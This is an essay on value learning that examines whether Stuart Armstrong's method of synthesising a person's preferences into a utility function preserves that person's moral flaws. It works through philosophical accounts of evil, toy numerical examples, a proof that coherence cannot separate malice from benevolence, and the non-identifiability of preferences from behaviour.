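# Idealising a morally flawed person: whether an AI that learns someone's preferences also keeps their vices

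## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence about them, so that no programmer has to write out its goal by hand. Some of people's preferences depend on false beliefs and others contradict one another, and a designer may well want to correct both faults before the AI acts on what it has learnt. But someone can want a cruel thing while knowing all the relevant facts and having consistent preferences, so these corrections may leave the cruelty in place. Most of the arguments about such people come from moral philosophers, who were debating them long before anyone thought of building a machine's goal from human preferences.

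A hypothetical senior official in a provincial government despises the foreign workers who live there. He is good at his job and well informed. He knows that the foreigners commit no more crime than his countrymen, and he knows what it is like for a family to live without running water. He wants the foreigners to go on living without it, and would not lay pipes for them even if the pipes were free. He is generous to his countrymen, even when he has to make sacrifices, and he has never wished to be a different sort of man.

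Suppose someone asks an AI to learn the official's preferences and act on them. The AI would find no false belief to correct and no contradiction to resolve. Presumably it would build good schools for his countrymen and keep the foreigners without water, and a capable system would do both well. The official's preference about the water is a moral flaw, meaning a preference that is wrong in content and does not depend on a factual mistake.

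### The vocabulary

The question in its present form comes from Stuart Armstrong. In 2019, as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he published a research agenda on turning one person's preferences into a goal for an AI. He explained it to Lucas Perry in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), and several of the everyday examples below are his.

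Armstrong had already co-written a paper showing that value learning cannot rely on behaviour alone, because behaviour does not settle both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. A man who orders a salad and leaves it on the plate may dislike salad, or he may be bad at choosing what to order. So Armstrong looks for preferences in the small mental models people use to compare situations. For example, someone imagines an evening at the cinema with a friend, imagines the same evening alone, and judges the first to be better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because the comparison leaves out almost everything else. The AI must collect many of these preferences and combine them, a process he calls "synthesis". The person whose preferences are combined is the subject, or H.

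The output of the synthesis is a utility function, usually written U_H, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that H prefers. A diner might give chocolate mousse a 3, cherry pie a 2 and maple pie a 1. Multiplying all the numbers by ten would change none of her choices. A utility function can represent very different kinds of preference, and U_H can give a high number to dry taps for foreigners as easily as to mousse. Armstrong points out that even a strict rule-follower has a utility function, with a one for obeying all the rules and a zero for breaking any of them. He wants a utility function mainly because it is stable, whereas preferences in a looser form tend to change with the order in which people meet their options.

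Coherence means that a person's preferences do not contradict one another. Armstrong's example is a diner who would swap mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse. She could keep swapping forever, though most people stop once they notice the circle. Breaking the circle makes her coherent, but she can break it at any point, so any of the three desserts can end up as her favourite. A person who cares about nothing is also perfectly coherent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *compelling villains and coherent values*, observes that people can have coherent beliefs without having coherent morals. The official can therefore pass a test of coherence.

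People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. For example, the ordinary preferences for eating cake and for being thin conflict, and someone may want the long-term one to usually take priority. In Armstrong's scheme, that meta-preference gives more weight to being thin and less to eating the cake. Wanting to be less spiteful is also a meta-preference, but the official has none of that kind.

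The idealised self is the subject as they would be after certain improvements, usually full information and careful reflection. If a diner with a peanut allergy orders a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts, her idealised self would order something else. Philosophers often take the improvement further, to a reflective equilibrium, where a person has adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until the two agree. Armstrong does not claim this for U_H. He thinks the push towards equilibrium favours simple preferences and discards too much of what people value, and he describes his own procedure as messier and meant to keep as much as possible. That policy protects a subject's odd and valuable preferences, but also the official's preference about the water.

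### What Armstrong wrote and what Perry said

Armstrong warns in section 4.2 of the agenda that the utility function U_H is not a philosophical ideal. If the subject, H, is bigoted or selfish, he writes, U_H will be too. Preferences that rest on false beliefs drop out or change, so H's factual mistakes do not carry over into U_H, but any evil in H does.

Perry put the point differently near the end of the podcast. He said that the process improves a person's incorrect beliefs but does not reflect "what you or I might call moral wrongness", and that an evil human's utility function will reflect the evil. He then asked whether one could synthesise the utility function, run a further idealisation inside the AI, and check whether the result is good. Armstrong's reply begins with "Yes", but he is answering this later question, so the reply is not clear evidence that he agreed with Perry's remark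 about moral wrongness. Armstrong did agree that in practice the work would be experimental and that people would check the outcomes.

The two wordings differ somewhat in meaning. "You or I" brings in an onlooker who judges the subject by a standard the subject may not share. Armstrong is reluctant to bring in such an onlooker. Earlier in the same conversation he says that he does not think any synthesised preference is "intrinsically wrong" as long as it reflects some of the original preferences, although it can be wrong from the original person's point of view if it strongly contradicts what they would want. The dry taps pass that test because the official would be delighted with them. Calling them a failure requires either Perry's onlooker or a reason to think that they violate the official's own standards.

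### Recording, preserving and endorsing

Armstrong's warning and Perry's version both depend on the word "reflect", which Perry uses in opposite ways in one sentence. The word is difficult partly because it covers three separate acts.

Recording a preference means stating truly that someone has it, as prison psychologists routinely do. An AI assigned to protect the foreigners would need an accurate record of what the official wants, probably more accurate than an AI working for him would need. Preserving a preference means giving it weight in U_H, so that the AI acts on it to some extent. Endorsing a preference means judging that its aim is good, or at least permissible.

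Someone can record a preference, or even preserve it, without endorsing it. A solicitor who notes that a dead client cut his daughter out of his will from pure spite has recorded the spite. If the solicitor then carries out the will, she preserves his wish, even if she thinks it shameful. Armstrong separates recording from endorsing in his own case. He says that someone could, with enough pressure, turn him into a Nazi, but he would not want to endorse that possible future self's preferences now. He might endorse those of a possible future self who is a saint. He concludes that anyone choosing which future preferences to accept needs criteria, and that these must come at least partly from what the person values now.

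For the foreign workers, everything depends on whether the AI preserves the preference. Their taps stay dry if U_H gives enough weight to keeping them dry, and it makes no difference to them that the designer disapproves. One could object that the distinction lets the designer off too lightly, since someone who knowingly gives a preference force, and was free to leave it out, has in effect called it permissible. I̶n̶

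 the solicitor's case the law decides what she must carry out. A designer who picks the synthesis procedure has no such excuse, and the objection seems right about designers who could see what they were preserving.

### Flawed people and evil people

"Evil" is a strong word for most people with bad preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* describes a man, John, who cannot help feeling pleasure at other people's pain. He does not want this pleasure, and it horrifies him. Todd Calder, the philosopher who came up with the example, thinks John deserves pity and that calling him evil would be like blaming him for a knee reflex. Peter Brian Barry's *Wickedness Redux* describes a second type of flawed person, taken from the philosopher Ronald Milo. This person has some real desire to do right but a stronger desire to do something they know is wrong, and they do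 it.

Both men have decent preferences that a synthesis can weigh against their bad ones. John's horror is a meta-preference that can reduce the weight of his sadism. The other man's desire to do right goes into U_H alongside the desire that overrides it, and may at least moderate the result.

On Barry's account, an evil person can recognise moral reasons and act on them, but knowingly crosses lines that decent people respect and feels none of the pain they would feel in doing so. Barry takes this lack of remorse as a sign that the evil person identifies with his desires, meaning that he has no inclination to change them. In Armstrong's terms, he has no meta-preference against his own cruelty.

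Daniel Haybron, in *Consistency of character and the character of evil* (2002), sorts philosophers' accounts of evil character into two groups. Extremity views hold that a person is evil if they have a particular vice, or a small cluster of vices, to a sufficiently extreme degree. Consistency views hold that a person is evil if they are vicious all the way through and have no "good side". Haybron defends a strong consistency view, on which an evil person lacks even modest redeeming qualities.

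Haybron takes his two test cases from fiction. Tony Soprano, the television gangster, murders his friends but loves his daughter and sometimes regrets what he does. Chad, in the film *In the Company of Men*, courts a deaf woman in order to hurt her and shows no kindness to anybody. Haybron counts Chad as evil and Soprano as less than evil, partly because decent people can still feel disappointed in Soprano, which implies that they still expect something of him.

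Barry rejects Haybron's strong view in *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil* (2010). He imagines the most vicious person conceivable, then adds a little patience or honesty. On the strong view, that person is no longer evil, which Barry finds absurd. He adds that hardly anyone lacks virtue entirely, so the strong view comes close to defining evil people out of existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Calder about Bob, who regularly tortures children for fun but is sincerely compassionate towards the elderly. Most people would call Bob evil. The extremity view therefore seems to be the better account of how people use the word.

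For value learning, though, the consistency approach captures something that extremity misses, which is whether the subject has any decent preferences to offset the bad ones. Extremity concerns only how strong the bad preferences are. By default, Armstrong's synthesis adds up a subject's preferences about the world, each weighted by how strongly the subject holds it. If Soprano is the subject, his better preferences may temper the result, and a designer can give them extra weight if they do not. A consistently vicious subject has no decent preferences to weight, so any restraint on the resulting utility function has to come from outside the subject.

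The official is a harder case than either Soprano or Chad. Barry describes a very similar man, who is kind to his fellow citizens and cruel to foreigners, and thinks it is fair to call him both kind and cruel, each within its own domain. On Haybron's strong view the official is not evil, since his generosity at home is real. Yet that generosity does nothing for the foreigners. He can want schools for one group and no water for the other without contradiction, and a procedure that adds preferences together can satisfy both in full. Armstrong thinks adding works well partly because very few human preferences are exactly opposed, and he is probably right about cases like wanting both cake and a slim waist. In the official's case, it means that his kindness never restrains his cruelty. A synthesis might extend his kindness to people in general, because part of its work is to extend narrow preferences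 to new cases, but it could extend his contempt just as easily.

If Barry is right that almost nobody lacks virtue entirely, designers will seldom encounter someone like Chad, and should worry more about subjects who are decent to some people and cruel to others. A subject like the official raises three questions. How much of his cruelty does a synthesis keep? Would he give it up if he reflected longer and more carefully? If not, who may decide to remove it?

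## How a synthesis of preferences keeps a person's moral flaws

How much of the official's cruelty ends up in U_H depends on what Armstrong's procedure does to it at each step. He wanted the procedure to reach an answer for any subject and to lose as little as possible of what the subject values. These two aims explain most of the details below and partly explain why the procedure preserves cruelty.

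### Finding the preferences

The synthesis starts from partial preferences, the judgements people make inside their own mental models. Armstrong's examples in *simple and composite partial preferences* include liking one painting better than another and not wanting to get punched. His *Partial preferences and models* defines the term more exactly. It splits the description of a world into x, the few things the person has in mind, and y, everything else. A partial preference is a pair of values, x₁ and x₂, together with the judgement that x₁ makes for a better world than x₂ whatever y is. For example, someone who dislikes punches prefers the world without the punch whether or not it is raining in Peru.

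The definition allows x to be about anything, so "the family next door has gone" qualifies as well as "nobody has punched me". Armstrong acknowledges that counting these judgements as a person's preferences is a choice that nothing in nature requires.

The AI also has to work out what the symbols in someone's head refer to. Armstrong would test each interpretation by whether it helps predict the person's behaviour. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a pattern of neural firing is supposed to mean hunger but occurs only when the person is having sex, it doesn't help predict when they will eat, so the interpretation is wrong. The same method should work for "foreigner" or "neighbour". An AI that used it on a bigot would learn both what he means by such words and what he associates with them.

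At any given moment people have only one or two of these models in mind, so the AI has to ask questions, which Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals. Each briefly describes an imagined situation and collects the person's reaction. Asking people to imagine themselves and their family in space is acceptable, but a long description that might sway their opinion is not. Some short questions still get complicated answers. In one of Armstrong's cases, ten firefighters could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10% chance that they all die. Answering means weighing several things against each other, and the AI should separate such composite answers from simple ones.

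The questions are short because asking can change the answer. Armstrong worries that a questioner can create new preferences, and that longer interaction can produce more extreme ones. For the same reason, he is wary of subjects who want to believe any long theory that sounds convincing to them, since acting on that wish would in practice remove the limit on long questions. He counts such conditional wishes only when a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the subject, would trigger them.

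These are sensible rules against manipulation. But a long conversation that could talk a bigot out of his bigotry looks much like one that could turn a tolerant man into a bigot. The rules exclude both, so the AI has to work with the subject roughly as he is at the time.

### Weighing and combining them

Each partial preference gets a weight for how strongly the subject holds it, and only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Armstrong worked through the procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), using an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes. The robot gives slightly different answers when the same question is worded differently, so each of its preferences has an average weight and a spread, and machine learning is needed to identify which differences are noise. In the agenda, he also reduces the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as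 what to do if plants turned out to be conscious, because people's concepts may no longer apply there. Cruelty to neighbours is an ordinary situation, so this reduction does not apply to a preference for it.

The AI next generalises the preferences by grouping similar ones together, so a fear of getting mugged in a particular alley might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. It can sometimes use the subject's own categories to do this. If someone strongly wants to be free of bias, for example, the AI could use their idea of what a bias is to sort their other preferences. Someone without that wish doesn't give the AI that category. Armstrong says the procedure will not separate moral preferences from other kinds unless the subject does.

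The preferences then need a common scale. Armstrong admits that he has not found an ideal way to provide one. The method he was using in 2019 scores the best possible outcome as one and the average outcome as zero. The AI multiplies each preference's scores by its weight and, for preferences about the world, adds the results.

Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum of a person's preferences. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. The murderous tendency is still in the sum, however, and the compromise is harmless only because a game can satisfy this man without anyone getting hurt. If he wanted his actual neighbours to suffer, a game would be a poor substitute, and the AI would presumably look for something that satisfied him more.

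Armstrong thinks preferences about one's own identity are more fragile than others, so the AI combines them differently, by default with a smoothed minimum. One such preference is wanting to understand black holes oneself, as opposed to wanting somebody to understand them. Suppose someone wants to be both honest and loyal, and each wish is scored out of ten. If the scores are added, a life that scores ten and zero is as good as one that scores five and five. A minimum counts only the lower score, so the first life is worth zero and the second is worth five. Smoothing keeps roughly this pattern but avoids abrupt switches. Armstrong's robot has a preference of this kind when a second robot joins it. It wants to have done at least as much good as its colleague, and until it catches up it cares far more about its own sorting.

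The smoothed minimum is meant to preserve people's identities, but some people see a vice as part of who they are. A man might pride himself on never forgiving an insult. As an identity preference, his vindictiveness would be harder to trade away than an ordinary grudge of the same weight. But Armstrong adds that the subject's own trade-offs should ultimately determine how preferences combine, so this is only the starting point.

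Finally, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Armstrong arranges them in levels so that none can increase its own weight. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower one. For example, a vague desire to live by some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. That seems right, but by the same rule a vague desire to be less cruel need not outweigh a strong preference for cruelty.

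### Anton and Bela

This example uses invented people and numbers. Anton and Bela must each choose whether to drive their neighbours out, leave them alone or help them. Both men feel some malice and some compassion towards the neighbours. Both also want to stop a series of thefts, which they wrongly believe the neighbours are committing.

| Preference | Drive out | Leave alone | Help | Anton's weight | Bela's weight |
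|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | +1 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Compassion | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wish to stop the thefts | +1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For Anton, driving the neighbours out scores 5 − 3 + 4 = 6. Doing the same for every option gives the first two rows below.

| Subject | Drive out | Leave alone | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton, with the false belief | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Bela, with the false belief | 3 | 0 | 1 |
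| Anton, without it | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bela, without it | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At first both men prefer to drive the neighbours out, and someone who only watched what they did might take them for the same sort of person. (Armstrong's scaling would strictly give the wish about thefts +1, −½ and −½. That changes the totals, but not the order in which either man ranks the options.)

Now the AI corrects the false belief. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. The AI keeps the wishes for happiness and respect, but steers them away from that person if the expectation is wrong. Anton and Bela likewise keep their wish to be free of thefts. But driving out innocent people does nothing to stop thefts, so every entry in the third row of the first table becomes zero.

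Bela now prefers to help. Anton still prefers to drive the neighbours out, although the correction has cut that option's lead over leaving them alone from six points to two. With the false belief gone, a subject in this example prefers to help exactly when his compassion outweighs his malice. Learning everything about the thefts would not change Anton's preferences any further.

Armstrong warned of this outcome in section 4.2 of the agenda. He writes that philosophers will tend to get a more idealised U_H because they have strong meta-preferences that push in that direction, and an honest synthesis has to include them. For the same reason, an honest synthesis of a bigoted subject's preferences produces a bigoted U_H. So if an AI built on Anton's preferences drives the neighbours out, the procedure has not malfunctioned.

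Armstrong soon gave up simply adding scores together, which raises the question of whether the result depends on addition. In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), he writes that addition fails. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is already implied, but addition counts it again and makes the gap too large. His replacement treats each partial preference as a requirement that two outcomes differ in utility by an amount set by the preference's weight. The AI then picks the utility function that comes closest to meeting all the requirements, with stronger preferences counting for more.

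This method also gives an answer when preferences run in a circle. Armstrong's example in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* is the opinion that Australian cities get nicer as one goes clockwise round the coast. If all the comparisons have equal weight, the closest fit gives every city the same score.

The new method gives the same results for Anton and Bela as addition did, because both methods use the strength of a preference and ignore what it is for. Let d be the gap between driving the neighbours out and leaving them alone. Anton's malice sets a target of 5 for d, and his compassion sets a target of −3. If the penalty for missing a target is the square of the miss, multiplied by the preference's weight, the AI has to minimise 5(d − 5)² + 3(d + 3)², which gives d = 2. For Bela the same calculation gives d = −1.

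### Why coherence cannot detect malice

Once the false belief is gone, Anton's scores are Bela's multiplied by −2, so they rank everything in opposite orders. If a test of rationality could fail Anton and pass Bela, a designer could use it to screen subjects without making any moral judgement.

The usual test comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to preferences among gambles, meaning outcomes that occur with stated probabilities. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". The test has four conditions, known as axioms:

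1. Completeness: for any gambles A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: A ≽ B if and only if the same ranking holds after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that they always rank gambles by the expected value of u.

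Now take any ordering that meets the conditions and turn it upside down. Write A ≽* B whenever B ≽ A.

The reversed ordering is complete because the original compares every pair. For transitivity, suppose that A ≽* B and B ≽* C. By definition, B ≽ A and C ≽ B. The original ordering is transitive, so C ≽ A, which means that A ≽* C. For continuity, make the same assumptions. Since C ≽ B and B ≽ A, some mixture of C and A is exactly as good as B in the original ordering. The same mixture is exactly as good as B in the reversed ordering, because reversal preserves ties. The reversed ordering satisfies independence because the original satisfies it for every pair of gambles, including the pair with A and B exchanged.

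The utility function −u represents the reversed ordering. A ≽* B holds exactly when B has at least as high an expected value of u as A, which is equivalent to A having at least as high an expected value of −u as B.

A test that checks only these coherence conditions therefore cannot distinguish benevolence from malevolence. It must give the same result for someone who always prefers that other people flourish and someone who always prefers that other people suffer.

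The exact reverse of a kind person would be odd, because she would want misery for herself as well as for everybody else. Real malice is more selective, but the theorem also allows it, because *any* assignment of numbers to outcomes gives an ordering that meets the four conditions. A designer could reverse only the part of a kind person's utility function that concerns one family, and the result would be just as coherent.

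Some people reject the conditions themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that humans or AI systems ought to conform to expected utility theory, and argues that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values have no common scale. Someone persuaded by this might drop completeness, but that would not help detect Anton's flaws. An ordering with gaps has the same gaps when reversed, and the other three conditions still apply equally to an ordering and its reverse.

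*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and this criticism is closer to the problem with Anton. The word "cruel" both describes his wish and condemns it, and both the description and the condemnation are lost when the wish is recorded as a score of 2 for driving people out.

### Whether general preferences are a safeguard

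So far Anton has had only three preferences, but real people have a great many. Some of these are very general and might keep the result within bounds, as Armstrong argues in section 2.8 of the agenda. He imagines that someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth, badly extrapolated, add up to a case for killing everyone. If the person also has a strong preference against killing everyone, the synthesis includes that preference too, which pushes the result away from that conclusion.

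The safeguard can work for a person who has the right general preference. Suppose that Anton also objects, with weight w, to driving anyone from their home. After the correction, his scores are 2 − w for driving the neighbours out, 0 for leaving them alone and −2 for helping them. If w is more than 2, he leaves them alone. If w is less than 2, he still drives them out. He never helps them, however large w is, because an objection to expelling people is not a reason to help them.

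Many subjects will lack the preference or will hold it with an exception. Anton might believe that nobody should drive *his* people from their homes, which is a general principle of a sort but doesn't protect the neighbours. The official in the province presumably doesn't want to kill everyone either, but he does want certain taps to stay dry, and a ban on killing everyone would permit that, along with almost all the cruelty in history.

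Armstrong also argues that even a rough approximation of U_H would avoid terrible outcomes. He imagines an AI that abolishes human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Anyone can see that most people would not want this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too and would avoid it. The last step of this argument fails in Anton's case. An intelligent AI could tell that most people would be appalled by the expulsion, but it could also tell that Anton wants it, and an AI that maximises Anton's utility function would act on his wishes.

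Armstrong also expects the synthesis to tolerate small errors. On the podcast he considered people who divide their allegiance between total and average utilitarianism. If a 50/50 split does not lead to disaster, he said, then a 45/55 split should not either, even though a powerful AI might produce quite different worlds in the two cases. This is plausible when both preferences are decent, but not when someone's malice and compassion are nearly equal. If Bela's malice had a weight of 2.9, he would help the neighbours, and at 3.1 he would drive them out. An AI that always takes the option with the highest score does so however narrow the margin, so a slight mistake in measuring Bela's feelings could drive a family from its home. Armstrong says that if a small change to the process led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach. By that standard, subjects like Bela are a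 serious difficulty for it.

Section 2.8 offers another safeguard, which does not depend on the subject. Armstrong asks how a synthesis of someone's true preferences could be a disaster when the only criteria for judging it seem to be preferences too. He answers that some considerations do not fit inside the procedure, so designers may check U_H against a few criteria of their own or have someone judge the result before it takes effect. He asks them to notice when they are overriding the subject. Such a check could stop Anton's AI, but the objection would come from the designers, not from Anton's preferences. Armstrong does suggest removing malicious preferences, but only when combining the utility functions of many people, which he treats as a separate task in *Combining individual preference utility functions*.

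### Why Armstrong keeps so much

Armstrong chooses not to filter preferences more strictly from the start, although doing so would be easy. He thinks the most obvious route to disaster is giving some preferences too much priority over others, and strict filtering is likely to do this. He also distrusts methods that lead very different people to similar conclusions, since such methods must discard most of what made the people different.

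Armstrong gives the example of a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. He becomes more compassionate, and then wants to be more compassionate still. After some repetitions he values insects as much as humans. Later he values rocks as much as humans, and he removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but no one ever compares the result with what compassion meant at the start. Armstrong proposes tying the outcome to the starting point, so that U_H is consistent but stays close to the actual person.

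This protects a fairly decent subject well, but in Anton's case it requires U_H to stay close to a man whose malice is stronger than his compassion.

It is hard to see why keeping the rest of a person's preferences should require keeping their cruelty, or why a simpler U_H would be kinder. Good and bad preferences can both be simple, just as both can be coherent. "Get rid of the neighbours" is about as simple as a preference can be, whereas compassion for people with different needs and histories is complicated. A filter that favoured simplicity could easily remove Anton's compassion and leave his malice. So Armstrong's reluctance to simplify is probably not why the malice remains.

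Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to Armstrong's aims, raised different worries in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). He thinks the procedure has too many hand-designed parts. People spent a long time trying to build image recognition from features that humans had designed and could understand, but much larger models with much more computing power eventually succeeded. He compares the agenda to a blueprint for a dam drawn by someone who has not yet studied how steel, concrete and water behave.

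Lucas Perry put a similar point to Armstrong on the podcast. Armstrong replied that in image recognition, engineers can tell whether a system has succeeded by comparing its answers with the right ones. Nobody has the right answers for a person's values, and anyone who did would have more or less solved the problem. He therefore adds rules such as "don't oversimplify" by hand, to prevent disasters that more data would not prevent.

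This reply seems fair, and it also applies to moral flaws. If the data don't determine how far to simplify a person's preferences, then the data about Anton don't determine whether his malice should count. Training a larger model on Anton would only give a more accurate picture of him.

Steiner's other worry is about meta-preferences. He writes that people often say things about how to reason about their own values "that would be disastrous if implemented", and that if he does not trust an AI, further steps of such reasoning make him trust it less. Meta-preferences are the main way a subject's own standards could reduce his malice, so their reliability matters. Anton might tell the AI that he is too soft-hearted and wishes he were tougher. The AI would then give his compassion less weight, and he would end up worse than he began. Armstrong's levels prevent a meta-preference from strengthening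 itself, but they do not protect against a bad one.

### What Armstrong has said since

By 2022 Armstrong had left Oxford for the company Aligned AI and was working on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where the picture of the world behind it no longer holds, as physicists did with energy after relativity. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he said that people's values are clearly not pieces of one well-defined utility function, and that human value has no true essence. This is less of a change than it sounds, since the 2019 agenda already treated U_H as something the AI constructs. He was also less committed to a particular method. He said that one could start with basic values and fit them to meta-preferences, do the reverse, or idealise people's feedback in ways they would themselves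 accept as idealisation, and that nobody really knows which will work better.

He does not withdraw the warning that an evil subject will have an evil U_H in any of these remarks, but one of his examples offers some hope. He described a fairly straight line from the sentence "all men are created equal" to votes for women, despite what he called a possibly huge contradiction with what its writers intended, and he counts this as a successful extrapolation of a moral concept. If he is right, extending a person's concepts can sometimes lead to something better than the person ever wanted, and a synthesis might do the same for a bigot who has at least one decent concept to extend.

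The difficulty is that a concept can be extended in more than one way. Armstrong notes that the everyday idea of temperature led to both a quantity in physics and the study of how hot or cold people feel. He also describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling faces with "happy" printed on them and unsmiling faces with "sad" printed on them. Given a smiling face with "sad" written on it, the AI cannot tell from its training whether the face or the word mattered. His approach is to have the AI generate several candidate interpretations. Anton probably has some idea of what a good neighbour is. One extension of that idea would include the family next door and another would include only people like himself, and everything he has ever said or done might fit both. An AI could produce both versions, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

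## Telling a factual mistake from a bad value

Armstrong's claim that a synthesis removes a subject's errors but keeps their evil assumes that someone can tell the two apart. This was easy with Anton, because the example listed his preferences and stated that one of his beliefs was false. An AI has no such list for real people, so it has to work out how much of what they do and say comes from mistakes.

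### Three explanations for one blow

A father hits his son whenever the boy disobeys. He may want the boy to suffer. He may want an obedient son and believe, falsely in this example, that pain will produce one. Or he may want a peaceful home but lose his temper. Each explanation leads to a different U_H.

| Explanation | What the father wants | Where he goes wrong | What an AI acting for him would do |
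|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | A son in pain | Nowhere | Hurt the boy more effectively |
| False belief | An obedient son | He thinks pain produces obedience | Look for something that does |
| Loss of control | A peaceful home | His temper | Help him to keep it |

The second explanation reflects better on the father, but it may not protect the boy. The father may value obedience so much that an AI following his preferences would frighten the boy in some other way to get it, unless another of those preferences ruled that out.

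*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair, (p, R). The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner, p, is everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The person's policy, π, specifies what they do in every situation, and a pair fits the person if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces that policy, so that p(R) = π.

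In these terms, the father's false belief and his temper are faults in p, and cruelty is a fault in R. To correct one kind of fault and keep the other, an AI must first split π into p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone does not determine the split. Even an AI that knows π completely, and so can predict everything the person will do, cannot rule out any reward function, because for every R there is some planner that turns R into π. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.

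Suppose the father's policy covers only two situations: he hits the boy after disobedience and leaves him alone after obedience. Let R_π give 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to anything else. Then at least three pairs fit him:

- A rational planner picks the action with the highest score. With R_π, it hits the disobedient boy, which scores 1, and leaves the obedient one alone.
- An anti-rational planner picks the lowest score. With −R_π, hitting a disobedient boy scores −1 and sparing him scores 0, so this planner hits him as well.
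- An indifferent planner follows π whatever the rewards are. With a reward of zero for everything, it still hits him.

The first father wants to do everything he does, so he never makes a mistake. The second always does what he least wants to do, and the third wants nothing at all. Few people would believe in the second or the third, but all three pairs of planner and reward predict the same blows on the same days. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves any pair's predictions unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R). So a kind father who plans sensibly has a counterpart who wants the reverse of everything the kind father wants, fails at all of it, and behaves in exactly the same way. Like coherence, behaviour cannot distinguish a set of preferences from its reverse.

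An AI that guesses wrong could fall far short of the best result that the person's true reward function allows. This shortfall is called its regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

One could show the father good evidence that pain does not make children obedient, and see whether he stops. In practice, the result would often be a good guide to whether he was mistaken or cruel, but it would not be conclusive. If he carries on, he could be cruel, or he could want obedience and be bad at learning from evidence. If he stops, he could have been mistaken, or he could be cruel and anxious about what the neighbours think. The test can distinguish these explanations only for someone who has already decided how he responds to evidence,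 which is part of p. Inferring beliefs from behaviour presents a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's world model, meaning its picture of how events depend on one another and which of them bring reward.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A program can run the simplest pair that fits the father to get his policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three pairs above. So in any reasonable programming language, all three are about as simple as the simplest pair. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs. Counting running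 time as part of complexity does not remove the problem.

This does not quite prove what the paper's title claims, because simplicity would still work if the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of the father, happened to be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is not. They point out that a sensible pair must state the strength of each of a person's biases, which is intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also argue that ideas of what is reasonable vary too much for anyone to derive them from behaviour, and cite the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions.

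These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the simplest way of generating a human being's behaviour may be just as complicated. And a pair that is only "about as simple" as another can still be much less probable. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add five bits, the kind father starts out 32 times as probable as his perverse counterpart. Physicists could also add a pointless double negation to any of their laws, but nobody takes this as a reason to give up on simplicity in physics.

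A reader called Veedrac raised an objection of this kind, suggesting that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person competently pursuing a good outcome from one incompetently pursuing a bad one. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation people choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described treating something as an agent in order to predict it, which he called the intentional stance. Armstrong added that an AI designer adopts an interpretation for another purpose, to find out what to maximise. Any of the three pairs can be used to predict the father's behaviour, but they differ completely as guides to acting on his behalf.

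If Armstrong is right about this, choosing the simplest explanation can't reveal a hidden fact about what a person wants, because there is no such fact. His view is controversial, and someone who thinks wants are real features of brains will reject it. But that person would then have a reason to look inside the brain, and the proof about behaviour would still stand.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly make these judgements about each other, and they often agree. *Normative assumptions*, a pair of blog posts on the same model, gives the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Almost everyone calls this a bias rather than a value, though behaviour alone does not require that reading. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern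 what counts as roughly rational and which rewards a person is likely to have.

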